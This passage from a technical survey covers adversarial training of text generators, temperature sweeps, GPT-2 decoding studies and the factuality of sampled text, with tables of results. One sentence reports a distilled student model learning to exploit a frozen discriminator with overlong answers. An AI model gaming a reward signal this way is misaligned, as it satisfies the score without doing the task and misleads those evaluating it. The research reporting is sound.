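On Reddit, adversarial training alone raised distinct-2 from 0.153 to 0.199, closing about a tenth of the gap to human replies. BLEU fell slightly, but three relevance scores based on word vectors rose. On Twitter, BLEU fell from 0.64 to 0.62, and three of the four other relevance scores fell by about 1% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the drops are partly due to the measures, since each compares the output with one human reply, and a bland reply is moderately close to almost any reply. Adding the mutual-information term raised BLEU well above the likelihood baseline on both datasets.

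People noticed much less of a difference. Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 Reddit messages. They preferred the adversarial model to the likelihood baseline 51.3% of the time for informativeness and 50.8% for relevance. They preferred the dual version to the same baseline 53.2% and 52.5% of the time. Against MMI-bidi, which only reorders the output of a likelihood model, the dual version won 51.6% of the comparisons for informativeness and tied on relevance. The plain adversarial model won slightly under half on both. Human replies beat the dual version about 60% of the time.

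Zhang and colleagues measured relevance but not factuality. In one example, a user asks why a certain company makes such poor phones and whether that isn't against the Japanese code. The human replied that the company is Korean. The likelihood model answers "I don't know how to use it", and the dual version answers "Because they aren't available in Japan." The second answer is clearly more informative, but nobody checked whether it was true. The evidence that extra variety made replies worse is therefore limited and mixed, because a few relevance scores fell slightly, others rose, and truth was not measured.

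### Comparing curves instead of points

Lowering the temperature also makes samples look better, so a GAN is worth training only if it does more than that. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) tested whether any GAN did. Many earlier papers had reported only quality, and a model that repeats one good sentence can get a perfect quality score. Adding a diversity score doesn't settle the comparison if one model writes better sentences and the other writes more varied ones.

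"Language GANs Falling Short" compares models with a *temperature sweep*, which generates text from each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity. This gives each model a curve instead of a point. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is the better choice for any user. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user wants. A training method that has the same effect as lowering the temperature only moves the model along its existing curve.

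Sweeping the temperature changes the conclusion drawn from a standard synthetic test. In this test, a small network with random weights, the "oracle", generates the training data, so its probabilities measure quality exactly. The score is the negative log-probability of a model's samples under the oracle, and lower is better. SeqGAN is an early GAN trained with policy gradients, and LeakGAN also passes information from inside the discriminator to the generator.

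| Model | Score under the oracle |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The GANs look better than the likelihood model at temperature 1, but at 0.4 the likelihood model easily beats both GANs. Quality alone is a poor guide, because at 0.001 (the last row) the model writes the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that each model gives to held-out data, which falls sharply when a model concentrates on a few outputs. On the two measures together, the likelihood model beat the GANs at every level of diversity.

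The results for news text are similar. BLEU-5 here measures overlap with real news sentences, so higher is better. A lower Self-BLEU-5 means more diversity.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN does worse than the likelihood model on both quality and diversity. SeqGAN is more diverse than the likelihood model at this setting but has much lower quality, so the table alone isn't enough to rank them. Across the temperature sweep, however, the likelihood model had a better quality-diversity curve than every GAN.

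BLEU is a weak measure of quality. Caccia and colleagues tuned a likelihood model to the same BLEU as real news, at a temperature of about 0.95, and its sentences still made little sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues obtained a nearly perfect BLEU-5 from a simple model that uses only the last few words, although its samples were very poor. But the ranking stayed the same when Caccia and colleagues evaluated samples with language models instead. They measured quality by scoring the samples with a model trained on real news. They also tested how well a model trained on the samples predicted real news, which depends on both quality and diversity.

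None of these measures penalises an invented fact. At temperature 0, the news model always produced a sentence beginning "The company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent", which doesn't make sense as arithmetic. Likelihood models gave better quality at each level of diversity, but quality here means fluency and resemblance to news, not accuracy.

The comparison otherwise favored the GANs. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN with improvements from several papers and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the likelihood model. The best versions had a long period of likelihood training, followed by adversarial training at the smallest learning rate, so they moved least from the likelihood solution. As soon as adversarial training started, the generator's entropy dropped sharply and its predictions of held-out text got worse. The samples looked better at the same nominal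 temperature, but lowering the original model's temperature would have improved them more for the same loss of diversity.

Raising the temperature during GAN training did not prevent the loss of variety. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, and those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text when sampled at the normal temperature. The network adapts to the high temperature by sharpening its probabilities, and they stay sharp when the temperature returns to normal.

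### Why diversity rose in one experiment and fell in the other

Adversarial training increased diversity for Zhang and colleagues and reduced it for Caccia and colleagues because they started from opposite ends of the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' dialogue generator takes the most probable word at each step. They don't state outright how their likelihood baseline decodes, but its low distinct-2 and replies such as "I don't know" suggest that it is deterministic too. With so little variety at the start, adding a discriminator and a source of random noise could only increase it. Caccia and colleagues started from a model that samples its words. Its output at temperature 1 is already about as diverse as the training data, so adversarial training had room to reduce that diversity.

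Zhang and colleagues did not compare their system with the same likelihood model sampled at several temperatures, which would have shown whether the discriminator was needed. Sampling alone brings n-gram diversity close to the human level in other experiments, while their best system closed only about a seventh of the distinct-2 gap on Reddit. But sampled replies might have been less relevant, so adversarial training could still have given a better compromise between diversity and relevance. The news results make that less likely but don't rule it out, because those models generated standalone sentences, not replies to a message.

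### Training a text GAN from scratch

Text GANs before 2019 nearly always began with likelihood training, which makes it hard to tell what the discriminator contributed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without that stage. Its discriminator scores the text after every word, so the generator learns where a sentence goes wrong and gets some signal even when every complete sentence is obviously fake. They also used very large batches, which reduce noise in the policy gradient, and regularised the discriminator to keep it from memorising the training text. Batch size made the biggest difference. None of the 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed.

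ScratchGAN closed much of the gap between adversarial and likelihood models. Its main success was on the *Fréchet embedding distance*, which compares the average and spread of vectors representing the meanings of generated and real sentences. On Wikipedia text, it did slightly better on this measure than a likelihood model across the temperature sweep. The measure is more sensitive to topic and overall meaning than to word order. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also used it to choose their best models, which gives ScratchGAN an advantage on it.

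The likelihood model did better on other measures. Its samples were more diverse according to the language-model scores, and it still had the better BLEU curve on news. The largest gap was in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 42 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 42 equally likely words. On held-out news the likelihood model scored 42 and ScratchGAN 154, so ScratchGAN gave the actual next word a probability nearly four times lower on geometric average. Likelihood training minimises perplexity, so some gap is expected, but one this large suggests that ScratchGAN gave almost no probability to many acceptable continuations.

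### Adversarial rewards for large language models

Adversarial training was still difficult with larger models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) compared it with likelihood training on Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models. With T5, it worked only when started from a checkpoint already trained by likelihood, and with PaLM 2 they found it very hard to stabilise. They had better results with a method that has no discriminator and instead adds a penalty to the likelihood loss to account for how each token affects the rest of the text. This method matched or improved task performance while increasing diversity. In a temperature sweep on PaLM 2, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity at low temperatures, though ordinary likelihood training was still competitive where accuracy was lower.

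*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that adversarial methods have returned mainly for robustness and alignment, no longer to teach models to write from scratch. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a discriminator to train a small "student" model to imitate GPT-5-Chat when only the larger model's answers are available. The discriminator compares the student's answers with GPT-5-Chat's, and its score is the student's reward. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the student, this raised the average score given by an automatic judge from 50.0 to 52.1. Likelihood training on the same answers reached 50.6, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

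Signs of the old difficulties remain. Both networks needed a warm-up, and a smaller student whose discriminator had none scored slightly below ordinary likelihood training. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They did not measure diversity. In a toy experiment, they trained a student that could form only one peak to imitate a distribution with several. Likelihood training spread the probability over all the outcomes, while adversarial training concentrated it on a peak the student could reach. Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage, which is reasonable for an assistant that needs one good answer, but the same behaviour made the earlier GANs lose in the temperature sweep.

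Updating the discriminator continuously creates another problem related to the trade-off between bland and invented answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that can give a correct answer, a hallucinated one or an unhelpful refusal. If an update shifts its mistakes from hallucinations to refusals, a discriminator trained only on the latest answers gets little further training in penalising hallucinations, and the student may drift back to them. Filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training improved the students by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on chat benchmarks. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found no benefit from a similar idea in 2019.

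The temperature sweep has outlasted the GANs it was designed to test, and researchers now use an equivalent for *diffusion language models*, which write many tokens in parallel over several passes. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) compares perplexity at matched entropy as well as at temperature 1, so that a model cannot score better just by writing less varied text. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a real shift of the curve, with a perplexity under a separate language model of 45.6, compared with 90.2 for an earlier method at the same word entropy and with four passes.

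The best recent evidence that a discriminator can protect diversity comes from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combined one with a separate measure of quality. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from a Reddit story-writing forum. The model's story earned a reward only if a language-model judge preferred it to a human story, and the reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the model's story was written by a human. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone raised it slightly more, while training with the discriminator alone barely raised it. But more than half of the stories from judge-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. When training used both, the stories stayed varied and much closer to the human mix of tones and styles.

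When the discriminator received full stories, it relied on their length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated widely during training. Damani and colleagues instead gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone, which made training more stable, but not fully stable. They also tried the usual way of preserving diversity, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. None of the penalty strengths they tried kept the stories as close to human ones as the discriminator did. They did not test a range of temperatures, so it is unclear how much of the lost variety a higher temperature could have restored to the model trained only on the judge's verdict.

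## Why the most probable text is dull: experiments with GPT-2

The dialogue models of 2015 produced replies of a few words, and a search for the most probable reply usually found "I don't know". GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in February 2019, could continue a text for several paragraphs, and at that length the same kind of search fails worse. Holtzman and colleagues gave the model the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and ran a beam search with 32 beams. The continuation attributed a study to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then kept repeating the university's name. Plain sampling from the same model produced a continuation in which the unicorns were cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that said "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues call such failures *degeneration*, meaning output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop.

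### Loops, and how probable human text is

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. For each decoding method, the model generated 5,000 passages by continuing the openings of web documents outside its training data for up to 200 tokens.

Loops form because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even for phrases they picked at random. Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once the repeated token is the most probable one at every step, but sampling can. If every token of a 20-token loop has probability 0.99, plain sampling leaves the loop on 18% of passes. At a temperature of 0.5, it leaves on 0.2% or less, so low temperatures also produce loops.

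The table compares the methods. Perplexity is calculated for the output using GPT-2 itself, so a low value means that the text was very predictable to the model. A passage counts as looping if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. HUSE, explained below, combines quality and variety into one score, with 1 as the ideal.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
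|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
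| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Beam search produces fewer loops than greedy decoding, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because wider beams produce shorter passages, which have less room to loop. With 64 beams or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

The perplexities show that the model assigns human text a far lower probability than beam-search text, so the poor output can't be explained by beam search missing good text that is even more probable. Human text's perplexity of 12.38 means an average probability of about 8% per token, against 68% for beam search. At those averages, 200 tokens of beam-search text are about $10^{184}$ times as probable as 200 tokens of human text. The probability of human writing also varies from token to token. It rarely stays high for several tokens in a row before the writer uses a less expected, more informative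 word.

Plain sampling, by contrast, produces text that is too unpredictable, with a perplexity nearly twice that of human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the long tail of unlikely tokens, which together receive too much probability. One sample about stranded whales contained an invented animal, the "umidauda".

Temperature, top-k and top-p can all be tuned to match the perplexity of human text. Holtzman and colleagues found that temperature and top-k still had problems with coherence at those settings. Perplexity is an average, so a text that alternates between very safe words and absurd ones may have the same perplexity as a sensible text. Top-p also had lapses, such as when its continuation of the whale story drifted into writing about birds.

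### A biased coin

Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and flip it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with probability

$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.000027$$

Any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of $0.9^{90}\times0.1^{10}\approx 7.6\times10^{-15}$, about 3.5 billion times less than all heads. But there are 17 trillion such sequences and only one with no tails. Sequences with ten tails therefore come up 13% of the time, and those with between 5 and 15 tails come up 94% of the time. All heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

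In information theory, a source's *typical set* is the set of sequences it nearly always produces. Their average log-probability per step is close to minus the source's entropy, which is −0.325 for this coin. The all-heads sequence averages −0.105, so it is too probable to be typical. The corresponding perplexities are 1.11 for all heads and about 1.38 for a typical sequence. GPT-2 shows the same pattern with a much larger gap, with a perplexity of 1.48 for beam search text and 12.38 for human text.

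Unexpected words in text are like the tails in the coin example. Each one is less probable than the most likely word, but a passage without any of them is very unlike what people write and contains little information. Lowering the temperature removes them gradually. At $T=0.5$ the coin lands heads 98.8% of the time, the average number of tails in 100 flips falls from ten to about one, and 29% of sequences are all heads.

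Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid writing the most probable text because they try not to state the obvious, a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice. They may be right, but the gap in perplexity is not evidence for Grice's principle in particular, because the same gap appears in any source that keeps choosing at random between options of unequal probability. For example, a typical sequence of tosses of a biased coin is also far from the most probable sequence.

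The coin example doesn't explain the loops. All heads really is the most probable sequence of tosses, whereas people almost never write the name of a university fifteen times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem, and loops do still occur in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that these models loop at low temperatures, and that a higher temperature reduces looping by making the model explore but doesn't correct the learning errors behind it. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, partly to avoid loops.

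### HUSE: catching missing variety

Human ratings can't detect a lack of variety, because raters see one text at a time. Suppose people write headline A half the time and headline B half the time, and a model always writes A. Each output is a good headline, so raters find nothing wrong. Perplexity on human text, like the training loss it comes from, does detect the missing B, but it barely penalises occasional nonsense.

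Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combined the two kinds of evidence in a score called HUSE. Its starting point is an ideal classifier that receives human and generated texts in equal numbers and guesses the source of each. The ideal score is twice the classifier's error rate:

$$L^*=2\min_f \Pr[f(x)\neq\text{source of }x]$$

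If the two kinds of text are identical, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate is one half and the score is 1; if they never overlap, the score is 0. In the headline example, the classifier attributes every B to a person and every A to the model. It is wrong only when a person wrote A, which happens in a quarter of all cases, so the score is 0.5.

As with a GAN, the best discriminator here depends only on a text's probability under the human distribution $P$ and under the model $Q$. The model gives $Q(x)$ directly. $P(x)$ is unknown, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of sentence frequency. HUSE plots each text by its average rating and the model's log-probability per word, then classifies it as human-written or model-written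 from its 16 nearest neighbours. The score is twice the error rate.

Using the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further success at telling the texts apart must come from the model's probabilities, which show what it fails to write, so the diversity score is

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

The model with one headline scores 1 for quality and 0.5 for diversity. The table shows results for two real tasks, writing headlines for news stories and replying to Reddit comments.

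| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Reddit replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Reddit replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A temperature of 0.7 greatly improves the ratings on both tasks, but it makes the output easier to distinguish from human text overall, because the loss of diversity outweighs the gain in quality. For example, one story reported that the Buffalo Bills had sacked their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". At 0.7 the model gave this headline almost no probability, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two people. It wrote instead that the Bills had sacked their "general manager", and raters found the two headlines equally typical.

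A system with a lower HUSE score is not always a worse product. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that some tasks require only quality, and a newspaper, for example, needs one good headline per story. The ratings also measure how typical a sentence sounds, so a false headline in the usual style could score well.

The HUSE scores for GPT-2 need more caution. Cutoff rules give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so nearly every human passage contains a word that the decoder could never produce. A classifier can use this to identify human text, so top-k and top-p at first scored close to 0 even though people liked their output. Holtzman and colleagues therefore generated the texts for these two methods from a mixture that gave the full distribution a weight of 0.1. At $p=0.95$ this adds at most about one tail token per 200-token passage, which removes the zeros while changing the text little.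 The top-p score of 0.97 comes from this mixture, while the score of 0.79 for temperature 0.9 had no such adjustment. The table also has only one setting for temperature alone, and top-k scores range from 0.19 to 0.94 depending on $k$. The results show that top-p works well at 0.95, but not that it is the better method.

### Quality against likelihood, and decoders at equal entropy

A fairer comparison sets each method to the same level of diversity, as Caccia and colleagues had done for GANs. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, did this for decoding rules. (This Zhang also worked on HUSE and is not the one who led the adversarial dialogue experiments.) They treat quality and diversity as separate goals,

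$$G(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\text{human rating of }x]+\lambda H(Q)$$

where $Q$ is now the distribution of texts after decoding, $H(Q)$ is its entropy, and $\lambda$ is how much a task values variety. It would be large for chit-chat and near zero for translation.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether likelihood is a good stand-in for quality. Crowdworkers rated 100 continuations from GPT-2 that covered a wide range of log-probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a decline the researchers call the *likelihood trap*. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length in their main experiment, that log-probability is an average probability of about 14% per token.

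One example opens with a passage about the Atlanta Falcons' 2015 season. A continuation in the normal range, with a log-likelihood of −74, sensibly compares the team with its 2010 side. A much more probable one, at −14, finishes the sentence and then copies the opening word for word. Very improbable continuations are strings of unrelated words. Each point on the curve averages only five continuations, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but the drop in quality at high probability is consistent with the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found.

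In the main experiment, GPT-2 continued 48 news openings by exactly 30 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used four decoding methods at five settings each and collected over 38,000 paired comparisons of nearly 10,000 samples. Each comparison was between two continuations of the same opening. The one the rater rated higher scored +1 and the other −1, while a tie scored 0 for both. Raters agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but a second pool of raters ranked the methods in the same order.

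For temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, quality fell as entropy rose, and plain sampling had the highest entropy and the worst ratings. The three methods were about equally good over a wide range of entropies and differed only at low entropy, where top-p was best, then top-k, then temperature. So the choice of method matters when a user wants predictable text, but otherwise the amount of randomness matters much more.

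### What temperature optimises

There is a mathematical argument in temperature's favour. Among all distributions over texts with a given entropy, the one with the highest expected log-likelihood under the model is the model's own distribution raised to a power:

$$Q_\tau(x)=\frac{P(x)^{1/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x P(x)^{1/\tau}$$

In this subsection and the next, $P(x)$ is the model's probability for a whole text $x$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove the result with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof that uses only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Let $R$ be any other distribution over texts. Then

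$$0\le D(R\,\|\,Q_\tau)=\sum_x R(x)\log R(x)-\sum_x R(x)\log Q_\tau(x)$$

The first sum is $-H(R)$. Since $\log Q_\tau(x)=\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log P(x)-\log Z$, the inequality becomes

$$0\le -H(R)-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_x R(x)\log P(x)+\log Z$$

and rearranging gives

$$\sum_x R(x)\log P(x)\le\tau\,\big(\log Z-H(R)\big)$$

The left side is the expected log-likelihood of texts drawn from $R$. If $R$ has the same entropy as $Q_\tau$, the right side is the same for both. $Q_\tau$ reaches this limit because its divergence from itself is zero, and every other distribution with the same entropy falls short. Therefore any decoder that produces more probable text on average than $Q_\tau$ must have lower entropy.

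The same inequality gives the version in *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), where $Q_\tau$ maximises expected log-likelihood plus $\tau$ times entropy. The temperature $\tau$ therefore sets how much variety counts relative to likelihood. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only likelihood counts, and the distribution concentrates on the single most probable text.

### Whole texts and single tokens

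The proposition is about whole texts, but programs apply temperature one token at a time, because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible text. The two procedures generally give different results, as a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows. In the example, the first token is A or B with equal probability. The two options for the next token have probabilities of 20% and 80% after A, and 50% each after B. The table shows the results of applying a temperature of 0.5 in both ways.

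| Text | Model's probability | Temperature on whole texts | Temperature on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the unlikely token | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| A, then the likely token | 0.40 | 0.542 | 0.471 |
| B, then either token (each) | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| All texts starting with A | 0.50 | 0.576 | 0.500 |

Applying temperature to each token leaves A and B at 0.5, because they are equally probable when the choice is made. Applying it to whole texts instead favours A, because A leads to the most probable text.

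*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. With $\alpha=1/\tau$, the probability of a text under token-level temperature is

$$\frac{P(x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_v P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})^{\alpha}$$

Each text has its own product of $Z_t$ instead of one constant $Z$. In the example, $Z_t$ for the second token is 0.68 after A and 0.50 after B. Dividing by the larger number reduces the relative probability of texts in which the model concentrates probability on a few next tokens. For the coin, $Z_t$ is the same at every flip, so the two procedures give the same result.

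Zhang and colleagues applied temperature to whole texts without computing $Z$. Their *selective sampling* draws a complete continuation from the model and keeps it with a probability proportional to $P(x)^{1/\tau-1}$. A text then appears in the output in proportion to $P(x)\times P(x)^{1/\tau-1}=P(x)^{1/\tau}$, matching the formula. To avoid the likelihood trap, they also discarded all continuations above the turning point of −58.09.

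Raters consistently ranked selective sampling below the other three methods. One reason is its fixed cutoff, which removed almost nothing for some openings and nearly half of the samples for others. Another experiment suggests a deeper reason, that raters' preferences depend on more than total likelihood. Zhang and colleagues paired continuations of equal total likelihood, one from token-level sampling at temperature 0.7 and one from plain sampling, and raters clearly preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7.

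Total likelihood therefore misses something that raters care about, plausibly how the improbability is distributed across tokens. A 30-token text has a log-probability of about −60 if every token has a probability of 14%, but also if 29 tokens have 19% and one has six in a million. The second text probably contains an absurd word. Token-level temperature makes such a word very rare, while selective sampling treats the two texts as equally good. The distribution in the proposition therefore optimizes a quantity that only partly tracks quality.

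Sequence-level temperature returned in 2025 as a way to improve answers to mathematics and science questions. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft. Their program picks a random position, regenerates the text from there and accepts or rejects the new version according to its likelihood. With $\tau=0.25$, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.6% with plain sampling to 74.8%. A low token-level temperature achieved most of this gain, reaching 69.0%, and the rest required generating about nine times as many tokens.

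Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers published so far don't reach the intended distribution and mostly keep the most probable of a few candidates. They trained models to match the distribution much more closely. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% for token-level temperature, but the base version collapsed into answers that were far too short.

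The collapse follows from the formula. Adding ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each reduces a text's probability to 11% of what it was, and raising that factor to the fourth power gives 0.013%. The formula therefore strongly favours short texts, just as a wide beam search did when it made GPT-2 stop at once. Talwar and colleagues point out that the less accurate samplers avoid this problem because they don't match the target distribution.

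### Likelihood is not truth

The proof does not depend on what a text means. If the model gave Rhea a higher probability than Titan as Saturn's largest moon, $Q_\tau$ would be just as optimal and would favour the false answer. A link between likelihood and truth has to come from the training data, and experiments have to establish how strong it is.

Zenn and Geiping measured how answer probability relates to correctness for Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually correct more often, especially in post-trained models. Among repeated answers to the *same* question, the correlation was as often negative as positive, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The models' probabilities help to identify which questions they can answer, but are a poor guide to which of several answers is correct. Decoding requires the second kind of judgment,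 since a decoder chooses among outputs for one prompt.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three different lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.2, and a wrong answer by one line with a probability of 0.4. Plain sampling is right 60% of the time. Sharpening at $\tau=0.25$ raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives 0.0016 for each correct line and 0.0256 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer now appears 84% of the time. The same arithmetic favoured the bland "I don't know" over hundreds of specific replies. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) describes this mechanism and tests sequence-level sharpening with a majority vote over eight answers. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage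 points.

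## Sampled sentences checked against Wikipedia

*How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) checked generated sentences against Wikipedia and compared the results for sampling and beam search. The GPT-2 experiments did not test whether sampled text was true.

The prompts were the titles and first sentences of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. The main model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 billion words of news. It continued each prompt by 256 tokens. An automatic fact checker then searched Wikipedia for evidence on the first five sentences of each continuation and labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to decide.

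They chose news after trying four training collections with a 124-million-parameter model. Training on Wikipedia gave a lower perplexity than news (8.31 against 12.23), but the Wikipedia model produced few supported statements because it tended to write endless lists of names that the checker could not verify.

### Supported sentences and distinct supported sentences

For the five sentences that follow a prompt, let $S$ be the set of supported sentences and $V$ the set of checkable ones, meaning those that are either supported or refuted. Let $S_u$ and $V_u$ be the same sets without repeats. Two sentences count as the same statement if they have the same label and the same Wikipedia evidence. Massarelli and colleagues average four ratios over all prompts:

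| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Supported, as a share of all sentences | $\lvert S\rvert/5$ |
| Supported, as a share of checkable sentences | $\lvert S\rvert/\lvert V\rvert$ |
| Distinct supported, as a share of all sentences | $\lvert S_u\rvert/5$ |
| Distinct supported, as a share of distinct checkable sentences | $\lvert S_u\rvert/\lvert V_u\rvert$ |

Suppose a text states three times that Titan is Saturn's largest moon, once that Galileo discovered Titan, and once that Titan is beautiful. The first claim is true, the second is false, and the third cannot be checked. The four measures are 60%, 75%, 20% and 50%. Repeating a true sentence raises the first two measures but does not raise the other two.

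Later factuality scores have been easy to inflate in the same way. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write repetitive biographies, and the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 54% to 78%. Training it to state obvious facts raised the share to 83%. When they counted only distinct and informative claims, the repetitive biographies scored 22% and the obvious ones 36%, compared with 50% for normal output. The "distinct" measures of Massarelli and colleagues remove repeats but still count obvious facts in full.

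### Results from the automatic checker

All figures except the 4-gram counts are percentages. The last column gives distinct supported sentences as a share of all sentences.

| Source of the text | Distinct 4-grams per text | Supported, of all | Supported, of checkable | Distinct supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 222.5 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 36.6 |
| Top-k | 143.5 | 13.0 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Top-p | 136.7 | 13.9 | 70.8 | 11.4 |
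| Greedy decoding | 67.4 | 19.6 | 78.7 | 12.1 |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 25.5 | 84.5 | 11.9 |
| Beam search with blocking | 92.0 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 15.3 |
| Delayed beam search | 112.1 | 17.5 | 79.0 | 12.7 |

Top-k produced 2.4 times as many distinct 4-grams as beam search, but the checker marked only 70% of its checkable sentences as supported, compared with 84% for beam search. The two methods barely differ in the last column, so beam search's large lead in supported sentences came mostly from repetition.

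*Blocking*, which stops beam search from repeating any run of 20 tokens, produced the largest number of distinct supported sentences of any decoding method. Human checking did not confirm this gain, because the search often avoided exact repeats through small changes of wording. In one example, the prompt correctly describes Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of George VI. Plain beam search copied that sentence repeatedly, while the search with blocking called her the "eldest daughter" and then the "eldest child".

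### What the added variety consisted of

Massarelli and colleagues also had people check the continuations of 200 prompts, with five annotations each. The table's last column is calculated from their figures. For top-k, distinct supported sentences made up 20.1% of all sentences and 41.2% of the distinct checkable ones, so about 49% of all sentences were distinct and checkable, and 29% were distinct and refuted.

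| Method | Repetitions | Supported, of all | Supported, of checkable | Distinct supported | Distinct refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 16.0 | 27.2 | 41.4 | 20.1 | 29 |
| Greedy decoding | 35.6 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Beam search | 38.7 | 44.6 | 64.6 | 20.1 | 11 |
| Beam search with blocking | 31.6 | 38.2 | 56.9 | 19.7 | 14 |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0 | 35.4 | 50.2 | 23.3 | 23 |

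The calculation is approximate because it divides averages taken over prompts. It can be checked on the share of repeated sentences, where its result is within two percentage points of the annotators' count for all five methods.

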